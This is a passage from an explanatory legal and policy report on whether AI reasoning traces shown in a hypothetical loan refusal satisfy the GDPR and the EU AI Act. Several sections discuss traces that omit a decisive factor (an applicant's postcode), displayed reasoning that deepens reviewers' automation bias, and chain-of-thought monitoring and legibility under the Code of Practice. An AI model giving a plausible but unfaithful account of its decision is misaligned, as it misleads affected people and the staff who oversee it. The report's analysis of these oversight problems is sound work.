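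People may not need the reasoning on screen all the time. Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch (2025), in *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants*, compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that users opened themselves. Among their 96 participants, letting users open the explanations reduced unnecessary mental effort, and lower effort was associated with more trust and better performance.

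*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) comes closer to measuring the two acceptance rates. It tested citations that link a chatbot's claims to the analysis behind them. In one experiment, people rated correct claims as more accurate when they had citations than when they had no explanation. In another, they seemed to rate incorrect claims as less accurate. Appropriate reliance requires this pattern, although rating a claim's accuracy is not quite the same as deciding whether to accept it.

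With both the arithmetic problems and the cited claims, people could check something other than the displayed text. To remove that option, Palod and colleagues chose problems that few participants could solve, and the benefits were smaller and less certain. The employee reviewing Ana's refusal can use her file to check her debts and income, but not the effect of her postcode.

### Scrutiny outside the laboratory

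All these participants knew they had to judge what they read, and in several of the experiments they earned money for correct judgments. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined what people do in ordinary conversations with chatbots. They used two public collections of conversations, one that users had shared and one that users had agreed to have recorded. In 368,644 cases, the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message responded to it.

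Another AI model classified these messages as checking the answer (for example, "What is your source?"), challenging it (disputing or correcting it), or accepting it (carrying on without doing either). Users checked or challenged the answer 28.7% of the time.

They didn't necessarily accept the other 71.3% uncritically, since someone who carried on may have looked the answer up elsewhere or known it was right. The records also don't show which answers were wrong, so nobody can calculate either acceptance rate from them. A low rate of scrutiny would be sensible if most of the answers were good.

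Biswas and Lin found that users were 1.28 times as likely to challenge an answer, relative to accepting it, when its record included reasoning text (95% interval 1.24 to 1.33). The figure for checking the answer was 1.21, but its interval of 0.90 to 1.63 is consistent with no difference. They adjusted for the model, the topic and the length of the answer, but models may write more reasoning for difficult questions, which would attract more challenges anyway. By contrast, *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites experimental work in which explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

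Users often had little to check. The chatbots invoked research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of these answers, although the detection method produced many false positives. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address.

Scrutiny also varied widely. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged at least 70% of the time. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing. In technical work, a wrong answer is often obvious because the program doesn't run, whereas the employee gets no such signal when a loan refusal is wrong.

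## Would a reasoning trace satisfy the GDPR?

If Ana lives in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles her to information about certain automated decisions, regardless of what the lender shows on screen. In 2025 the EU's highest court interpreted this as a right to an explanation. The lender has to provide it because it is the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. The two leading judgments are about credit scores and don't mention language models, so applying them to reasoning traces is analysis, not settled law.

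### The provisions and an old dispute

| Provision | What it says |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Controllers must tell people about automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 13 covers data that come from the person, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere. |
| Article 15 | People can obtain the same information on request, along with their personal data. |
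| Article 22(1) | People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. |
| Article 22(2) | There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. |
| Article 22(3) | Under the contract and consent exceptions, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. |
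| Recital 71 | The safeguards should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". |

Legal scholars have long argued over the provisions in the last two rows. Recital 71 lists an explanation among the safeguards, but Article 22(3) doesn't. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. Before the GDPR took effect in 2018, sceptics argued that people would get only a limited right to be informed about a system's logic, and no right to an explanation of a particular decision. Others replied that information is hardly "meaningful" if it doesn't help people contest the decision they received.

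### When is a decision solely automated?

Ana's claim to an explanation is strongest if Article 22 covers the lender's refusal, because Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least" in those cases. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. But an employee at Ana's lender confirms refusals, so the lender could argue that a person made the decision.

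The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 weakens that argument. SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

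The Court of Justice of the EU (2023) held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Calculating a score can meet all three conditions, the Court held, when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

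The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to tell OQ about the logic behind her score. The bank might have to tell her, but it generally wouldn't have the information.

By the same reasoning, the model's output could be the decision in Ana's case if the lender's staff confirm nearly all its refusals. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA was a separate company, and the Court did not say how much review by a lender's own staff would take a decision outside Article 22. The lender could argue that the displayed reasoning gave staff something to review. Ana could point to the hiring experiment, in which reasoning made people slightly less likely to overrule the AI. A record of how often the lender's staff overrule the model would be better evidence than the displayed reasoning or the experiment.

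A good explanation would not make an unlawful decision lawful. The Court reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Unless an exception applies, the lender may not leave the decision to the model.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the EU addressed explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

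CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it didn't have to tell her more because of its trade secrets. It had given her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company arrived at the score.

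That decision was final, but CK still didn't get her explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused because, it said, the company had already met its obligation, even though the company had told her nothing new since the court ruled against it.

CK then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's minimum list had four items:

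- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

She had good reason to want to check the company's information. The score it gave her indicated very good credit standing, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information was wrong. It asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can check its accuracy.

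The judgment of 27 February 2025 largely settled the old dispute. In paragraph 57, the Court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The right exists mainly so that people can contest a decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Under paragraph 58, the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using someone's data to reach a specific result. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand.

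Under paragraph 59, a controller cannot comply merely by sending a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. Under paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from explaining it.

In paragraph 62, the Court suggested an easier method for profiling like CK's. The Vienna court could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far different data would have changed her result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that scholars proposed in 2017.

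The Court also addressed the two conflicting assessments. If the company had withheld the profile that the operator acted on, CK could obtain it through her right of access to her own data (paragraph 64). If the results did differ, the company also had to explain the difference, including how it had arrived at the assessment behind the refusal (paragraph 65).

### Would a raw trace or a summary be enough?

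A raw trace of several thousand words would probably not be enough by itself. A trace that recorded every step would be the kind of detailed description that paragraph 59 rules out. In practice the trace leaves steps out, so Ana would get something just as hard to read but less complete. A short, clear trace could meet the requirements of form, but it would still have to describe what the lender's system actually did.

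"Actually applied" is close to what researchers mean by "faithful". The legal standard may be less demanding, because the Court requires relevant information, not every causally important factor. But a trace that omits Ana's postcode would probably fail even a lenient standard, because the postcode is part of her personal data and under paragraph 61 she should be able to find out that the model used it.

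The lender could meet this part of its duty without any trace. It knows what it sent to the model, so it can list the fields, including the postcode. The list wouldn't show how much the postcode mattered, but it would give Ana a reason to ask, which "debt too high for income" does not. The German law at issue in the SCHUFA case went further. It did not allow companies to use scores based exclusively on address data, and if they used any address data, they had to notify the person beforehand and document the notice. (The German court had serious doubts about whether this law was compatible with the GDPR, partly because it regulated how companies used scores but not how they calculated them.)

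A trace may also leave out parts of the lender's procedure, such as its instructions to the model, any minimum income and what staff check before they confirm a refusal. These are arguably part of the "procedure and principles". If the lender has told the model to be stricter in certain areas, an explanation that left this out would be hard to defend.

A reasoning summary fits the required form better. The Court cites guidelines under which controllers should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria behind a decision, and a short summary, or even the single line on Ana's screen, is simple. But the summary may be incomplete, and the lender can't check it against the original. Nothing in paragraph 58 excuses a controller who passes on a wrong account in good faith, so a lender that relies on a summary probably bears the risk that it is wrong.

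Paragraph 62 gives the lender a safer option, which is to resubmit Ana's application with different values and tell her which changes would have led to approval. A statement such as "we would have approved you if your debts had been €4,000 lower" can be true whatever the trace contains. However, the lender chooses which values to change, and if it changes only her debts, Ana learns nothing about the effect of her postcode. The Court refers to variation in the personal data "taken into account", which suggests that the lender should vary the postcode too, but it says only that a national court could accept this method.

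The raw trace might be more useful to Ana under another part of Article 15, which entitles her to a copy of her personal data. In paragraph 64 the Court treated CK's credit profile as something she could obtain a copy of, although the company had generated it. A trace that contains a judgment that Ana's debts are too high, or the default rate in her postcode, is also an assessment of her. She could argue that it is her personal data, and that she should receive it even if it is too long and messy to serve as an explanation. That argument goes beyond what the Court decided. The easiest test case would involve a lender that runs an open-weight model and keeps the raw traces in its own files.

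### Hidden reasoning and trade secrets

Hidden reasoning doesn't automatically breach the GDPR. The Court notes in paragraph 60 that controllers don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, and a lender that can explain a refusal in another way may not need the trace. But the lender has a problem if the hidden trace is the only explanation. The Court did not accept complexity as an excuse, and it would be odd if a lender could be excused because it bought a system whose maker hides the reasoning.

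The provider might argue that the trace is a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. Hidden traces could well qualify, since providers encrypt them and rivals want them for training.

Even so, a trade secret is not a complete defence. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a business or trade secret. In paragraph 75 the Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. Under Recital 63, the outcome should not be "a refusal to provide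 all information".

This procedure could work quite well for traces. They are commercially valuable mostly in large numbers, so disclosing one trace about one loan would do the provider little harm. An authority could also read the whole trace in confidence and give Ana only the sentence about her postcode, if there is one.

But the procedure depends on the controller having the information, and Ana's lender may have only an encrypted copy. The SCHUFA case raised a similar problem, which the Court solved by treating the scoring company's own work as a decision. That solution fits a model provider less well, because SCHUFA set out to score people, whereas a provider supplies a general-purpose model and may handle Ana's data only on the lender's instructions. In that case, the provider would be a processor under the GDPR and the lender would be the only controller.

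A data protection authority might still be able to obtain the trace. Article 58 lets it demand the information it needs from processors as well as controllers. It could ask the provider for its stored copy or, if the provider kept none, have the provider decrypt the lender's copy. Even then, the trace might not mention the postcode.

### Does the explanation have to be true?

Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, objects that the law gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. Displayed reasoning makes this objection more pressing because a language model can easily generate a plausible reason for every refusal. If any plausible text were enough, the right might do little more than calm people down, as the paper's title suggests.

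The best argument that the GDPR requires an accurate explanation is the Court's phrase "actually applied", which appears in its formal ruling as well as its reasoning. A company that describes a procedure it didn't use has not complied with the ruling. The treatment of CK's two assessments supports this reading, because the company could not meet its duty by explaining the favourable assessment and ignoring the one that lost her the contract.

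Metikoš's objection is stronger if it is about proof. The Vienna court asked whether CK must be able to determine if the decision was actually based on the information she received, and the Court of Justice did not answer directly. Paragraph 63 is about whether people can verify the personal data used in a decision. That is a different question, because the lender could have Ana's income and debts right and still give a false account of why it refused her.

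The Court also did not adopt the expert's proposal to give CK a list of other people's scores for comparison. If an explanation would involve trade secrets or other people's data, the controller has to submit the information to an authority or a court. Ana therefore seems to have a right to a true explanation but no clear right to the evidence she would need to check it.

CK could see that something was wrong, because a very good score doesn't fit with a refusal. Ana has no such clue, since "debt too high for income" fits her refusal. The lender could find the problem by changing the postcode and running the application again, but it has little incentive to look for something it would then have to disclose. The provider can read the raw trace, but that may also omit the postcode, and the provider has no particular reason to examine this one.

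That leaves the authorities and the courts, which can demand information. But somebody usually has to complain first, and Ana doesn't know she has anything to complain about. An authority that inspected lenders on its own initiative, and tested their systems instead of reading their explanations, would be much more likely to discover the postcode's role.

National cases give little reason to expect a quick remedy from individual complaints. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) examines cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU, covering the scope of the right, the content of the explanation and the balance with other interests. It concludes that the GDPR leaves many legal questions unanswered, as does the separate right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act.

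All three kinds of question came up in the disputes behind the two judgments. OQ and SCHUFA disagreed about who had made the decision, CK and Dun & Bradstreet disagreed about how much detail was enough, and both companies relied on trade secrecy. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint because it had not been shown that SCHUFA was breaking German law. In CK's case, the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian decision in her favour, and it left the court in Vienna to finish the case.

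The judgment prompted Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), to write within two weeks to the trade association for financial service providers to make its members aware of the right of access in credit scoring. A letter like this may help more applicants than a lawsuit, because companies can change their explanations before anyone sues. But that depends on the companies' willingness to change them, and the letter doesn't help Ana detect a false explanation.

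### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. One amendment would clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. This would help lenders such as Ana's, because people can also assess loans.

The Commission also wanted to reword Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The practical effect is debatable, since automated decisions would still need one of the same three grounds. But the Court relied partly on the present wording when it concluded in the SCHUFA case that Article 22 is a prohibition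 in principle, so a new wording could reopen that question.

Member states seem to have resisted this part of the proposal. EDRi, in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, because it appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a working paper from June, also omits Article 22 from a list of GDPR changes. However, the recitals of the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating text from later that month, still include the clarification about contracts. Lenders might therefore gain a broader exception even if the right keeps its present form.

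Changes to access requests could matter more to Ana, because her right to an explanation comes from Article 15. The GDPR already lets controllers refuse or charge for excessive requests, and the June working paper lists new criteria for deciding which requests are excessive. Some member states wanted to require only that controllers have "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive or abusive. The Council's presidency warned that this would affect people's ability to exercise their rights and could lead to more disputes.

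The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Negotiations on a final text can't begin until it does, and the current Article 22 applies in the meantime.

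## What does the EU AI Act require to be explained, and to whom?

While the GDPR protects Ana because the lender used her personal data, the EU AI Act regulates the system the lender used. Most of its transparency rules benefit the organisations and employees who use AI systems, and only Article 86 entitles the affected person to an explanation. None of these rules mentions reasoning traces, so whether displayed reasoning satisfies a given rule depends on who that rule requires to understand the system or its decision, and what they need to understand about it.

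The rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, such as hiring, marking exams and deciding benefit claims. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), an Austrian legal opinion on Article 86, explains that Annex III also covers credit assessment, except for fraud detection. The lender's system would therefore be high-risk, but a chatbot that shows its reasoning to someone planning a holiday would not. Most of the displayed reasoning that people see probably falls outside all the rules in this table.

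| Recipient | Articles | What the Act requires | Would displayed reasoning do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer, such as Ana's lender | 13 | A system it can interpret, with instructions | It can help |
| The employee who oversees the system | 14 | The means to understand, question and override it | It can help or do harm |
| Those who monitor or investigate the system | 12, 19, 26(6) | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | The Act doesn't ask for it |
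| The affected person, such as Ana | 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | It can supply part of the second item |

The requirements in the first three rows don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems such as the lender's, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The lawmakers' main reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start to depend on its own finding that the standards were available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

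### What the lender has to understand

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, any foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.

Displayed reasoning can help the lender interpret the system's output, because "refuse" with a reason is more informative than "refuse" alone. But most of what Article 13 requires concerns the system's behaviour over many cases. The lender can't learn from the trace of one refusal how often the system is wrong, or whether it is wrong more often in some postcodes than in others.

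The instructions must also be "complete, correct and clear", and this requirement applies to what providers write about displayed reasoning. Traces often omit something that changed the answer, so a manual that described the panel on the lender's screen as "the reasons for the decision" would arguably be incorrect. A better manual would describe the text as a summary that may leave out a deciding factor, and would tell staff not to treat it as complete.

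Who has to write that manual depends on whether the lender buys or builds its system. If it buys a finished loan-assessment product, the seller is the provider. If it builds its own system on a general-purpose model, it will usually be both provider and deployer, and the model's maker will be a supplier. The lender would then be responsible for the transparency of a system whose hidden reasoning it can't read. Article 25(4) helps somewhat by requiring a written agreement between provider and supplier on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 regulation makes breaches of this rule punishable by fines. A lender could use the rule to ask for readable traces, although the supplier might reply that test results would serve the purpose better.

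### Does Article 13 help people contest decisions?

All the information required by Article 13 is for deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*, an online edition of the amended text. The article mentions affected people only as a group whose rights may be at risk or for whom the system may perform differently, and it doesn't mention contesting or reviewing a decision. It also doesn't require every system to be able to explain its outputs, since the instructions have to describe that ability only "where applicable". Technical papers sometimes read more into the article, for example by claiming that it requires explanations sufficient for people to contest decisions.

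The claim has some basis, because a lender that doesn't understand its own system can't explain a refusal to Ana. In practice, deployers will often need transparency before they can explain decisions to applicants. Article 13 also links the required transparency to the duties of providers and deployers in Section 3 of the same chapter. But the right to an explanation is in Article 86, in a different chapter. Recital 171, which accompanies Article 86, comes closest to the idea of contesting a decision, because it describes the explanation as a basis for people to exercise their rights, whereas the GDPR mentions contesting explicitly.

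Someone who believed this mistaken claim might tell Ana to demand an explanation from the company that sold the system, but the Act gives her a right to one only from the lender.

Summaries of the Act contain similar slips. *Section 4*, a guide on an independent website, states that both providers and deployers must support the right to an explanation, although Article 86 names only deployers. In the European Commission's *Article 86*, the Commission's summary, which isn't legally binding, refers to decisions "made by high-risk AI systems", but the legal text below it covers decisions that the deployer takes based on a system's output. Ana needs the lender's reasons because the lender made the decision. The system's reasoning trace would look like the natural explanation if the system had made the decision, but it is at most evidence of some of the lender's reasons.

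### The employee who confirms refusals

Article 14 is about the people who oversee a system while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the provider must enable them to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when something is going wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
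- interpret the output correctly, using the tools available
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Displayed reasoning could count as one of the tools for interpreting the output. If it lists Ana's monthly income as €1,900 but her payslip shows €2,900, an employee who reads it can correct the mistake. But it may also worsen automation bias, as the hiring experiment suggests. Displayed reasoning has little to do with the power to override, which depends on whether the lender gives its staff the authority and time.

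Article 14 requires that people can "remain aware" of automation bias, and a provider might meet that requirement by printing a warning above the panel. But the article also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, which is a higher standard. A warning would be a poor response if the provider's own tests showed that the panel led reviewers to confirm more unsound refusals.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how hard it would be to enforce a duty about awareness of the bias. It also argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes. In Ana's case, for example, the seller of the system can do little if the employee has forty refusals to confirm before lunch. Article 26 does require deployers, such as the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training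 and authority, but the Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a file.

For certain biometric identification systems, Article 14 of the Act requires a check that it does not require for loan decisions. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. They must confirm the result itself, whatever reasons the system displays.

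### Logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks, monitor the system after release and check how it is operating. Under Articles 19 and 26(6), providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial regulation requires.

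A log can meet these requirements without containing any reasoning. It could record the time, the model version, the input data, the output and whether an employee overrode it. Such a log might be better for Ana than a trace, since it would show that her postcode went into the model and would let someone rerun the application without the postcode. A lender with an open-weight model could also log the raw trace, which Article 12 doesn't prohibit.

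These articles don't specify whether a reasoning trace is part of the log. If the trace is hidden, the lender may hold an encrypted copy, controlling the file but not the key. Article 13 requires instructions, where relevant, on how deployers can "collect, store and interpret" the logs, but nobody at the lender can interpret an encrypted trace. The most natural reading is that the lender must keep whatever its system logs, but doesn't have to keep readable text it never received.

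Ana can't demand the logs under these articles. An equality body might get further on her behalf. Under the amended Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documentation created under the Act from the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. That authority must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. For an investigation into postcodes, a year of inputs and outcomes would be worth more than a year of traces. (What logs can prove in a lawsuit is a separate matter.)

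### What Article 86 gives Ana

Wendehorst and Dorffner describe Article 86 as the only individual right, in the strict sense, that the Act gives to affected people. The Commission's original proposal didn't include it, and the European Parliament added it fairly late. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

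Displayed reasoning is almost no use for explaining the system's role in a decision. Ana needs to know whether the model's answer is final, what the employee checks and how often staff overrule the model. The lender has reliable access to this information, unlike the model.

An accurate trace or summary could help the lender explain the main elements of the decision. Because only the "main" elements must be explained, the lender can leave out minor factors, but it would struggle to argue that the postcode was minor if changing it would have reversed the outcome. The decision may also have elements that were not in the model's input, such as the lender's limit on total lending that month.

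Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR has provided much of it. But unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, only that the deployer took it on the basis of the AI system's output. Recital 171 narrows this to decisions based mainly on that output. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that the lawmakers must have meant to add something to the GDPR, and that Article 86 therefore covers any use of AI that by its nature can substantially influence the result. They accept that the SCHUFA judgment removed much of the need for a separate right.

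Suppose the employee at Ana's lender studied each file properly and sometimes overruled the model. Ana might lose her claim under the GDPR, because a person made the decision, but still have one under Article 86 of the AI Act.

The lender might reply that the model only assisted with the decision. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that don't materially influence decisions, and most commentators think this exemption also limits Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree, but only if the system, as the provider designed it, falls within the exemption. A lender that bought a high-risk system couldn't avoid explaining a refusal by claiming to have used it only in a minor role. Otherwise, they point out, deployers could escape the duty whenever they liked.

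A lender that ignores Article 86 may not face much of a penalty. The Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for breaches of certain articles, but Article 86 isn't one of them, so the consequences depend mostly on the penalties each member state adopts.

### Has Article 86 applied since August 2026?

On paper, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 113, reprinted with the amendments in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, makes the whole Act apply from that date, with listed exceptions, none of which mentions Article 86. The 2026 regulation postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also treats the postponement as limited to Chapter III.

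Article 86's scope before December 2027 is much less certain. The article covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, Article 6(2), is in one of the postponed sections. If no stand-alone system is legally high-risk yet, Article 86 has nothing to apply to.

Article 111(2) creates a further obstacle. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when the postponed rules start to apply, "this Regulation" applies to its operators, who include deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. The wording covers the whole Act except its bans on certain practices, so it seems to include Article 86. Any system that refuses Ana a loan today is in service before December 2027.

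There are also respectable arguments that Article 86 already applies. The lawmakers could have postponed it by name and didn't. They justified the delay by the lack of technical standards, but a lender doesn't need one to tell Ana why it refused her. Annex III itself isn't postponed, so a court could treat the systems it lists as high-risk for the purposes of Article 86. The Act's general transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, have mostly applied since August 2026. If Article 111(2) were read literally, as suspending the whole Act for existing high-risk systems, an ordinary chatbot would have to follow those rules while an existing high-risk one wouldn't. White & Case advise businesses that the rules still apply to high-risk systems, which assumes that Article 111(2) doesn't suspend them.

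The question remains open, but the text favours the narrower view, because both obstacles are in the wording of the articles and most of the replies rely on the law's purpose. Ana would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027. She might not even know she had reason to invoke it, since Article 26(11), which requires that people be told when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, is one of the postponed rules. For now, the GDPR is her better route to an explanation.

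The lender's existing system could stay outside the Act even after that date, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) A lender that uses a reasoning model may not keep that exemption for long, because providers replace their models every few months. Switching models could well count as a significant change, though the article doesn't define the term.

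### Readable reasoning in the Code of Practice

The Act also regulates the companies that make general-purpose models, and here an official text does mention reasoning traces. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission (2025), is a voluntary set of commitments through which providers can show that they meet their obligations. Its chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains on its page about the Code. It uses the term "chain of thought" in five places:

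| Part of the Code | What it contains | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5, monitoring methods | Monitoring hidden chains of thought | One of eleven examples |
| Measure 3.5, outside evaluators | Free access to the model's chains of thought, "if available" | A commitment, with an exemption |
| Measure 5.1, training data | Filtering out data that might lead to unfaithful traces | An example |
| Measure 5.1, emerging methods | Achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning | The last of eight examples |
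| Measure 7.5, reports to the AI Office | Information that a model's chain of thought has become less legible | An example |

The Code names readable reasoning as a safety measure but gives it little weight. It appears among "other emerging safety mitigations", in a list from which companies may choose, so a company could follow the Code without making its models' reasoning readable if its other measures were adequate.

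The commitment on access is stronger. Companies that sign the Code promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators access to their most capable models, including the chains of thought. A model is exempt if it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that already meets the Code's criteria. This partly addresses the complaint that only providers can read the original traces. But the evaluators study risks from the model as a whole, and the commitment doesn't give them the trace of Ana's application.

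The example about legibility has become more relevant with models such as GPT-6 Astra, which writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors. The developer would report such a change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, and the public would see at most a summary.

A recital of the 2026 regulation describes codes like this one as having "limited legal effect" and states that following one doesn't create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. Providers may still rely on a code that has been officially assessed as adequate.

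The AI Office has stronger powers when one company, or companies in the same group, supply both the model and the system built on it, as with a provider's own chat app. The Office can then order access to the system, explanations of it and the retention of data. These powers could presumably extend to hidden traces. They wouldn't cover Ana's lender, which built its system on another company's model. Cuatrecasas adds that systems used by financial institutions under sectoral rules are outside the Office's exclusive control.

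### Guidance from regulators

Outside the Code, official guidance is scattered, and it is unclear whether the European Data Protection Supervisor or any national regulator has addressed reasoning traces specifically. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guideline on human oversight under Article 14. Austria's social affairs ministry commissioned a study of Article 86. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025) found that the article contains no detailed instructions on what companies must tell people, so the project produced two manuals, one for companies and one for consumers. At that time there were no judgments on Article 86, and only one question was pending before the Court of Justice, in *Yettel Bulgaria*.

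The Commission still has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. These would be a good place to settle whether a reasoning summary counts as a tool for interpreting an output, and whether a trace belongs in the logs. The guidelines don't have to cover Article 86.

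## Must a stated reason be the real reason?

The EU's rules on explanation are mostly based on the assumption that Ana needs to know how the lender reached its decision. The best defence of displayed reasoning is that an institution instead owes people a good reason that they can check against the facts and the rules, whether or not that reason caused the decision. On this view, "Debt too high for income" would be acceptable if Ana's debts exceed the lender's limit, even if her postcode tipped the model towards refusal.

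### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, which argued that people often don't know what influenced them. In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it.

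Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer "why?" by naming whatever cause seems plausible, so they are right only when the real cause is an obvious one. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people who think aloud during a task can report what they are attending to, while people questioned afterwards often have to guess. A reasoning trace is more like thinking aloud, which counts in its favour, but in the hint tests traces also omitted decisive influences.

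A human loan officer could therefore refuse Ana because of her address and sincerely write "debt too high". Institutions nevertheless value written reasons because other people can test them. Without knowing what the inspector was thinking, a tribunal reviewing a tax decision can ask whether the facts are right, the rule exists and the conclusion follows. It could ask the same questions about a text written by a model.

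### Justifiable AI

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) develops this idea using the example of credit scoring. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the case they make for it. He argues that technical explanations of AI often offer something similar to a record of firing neurons, which nobody expects a judge to provide.

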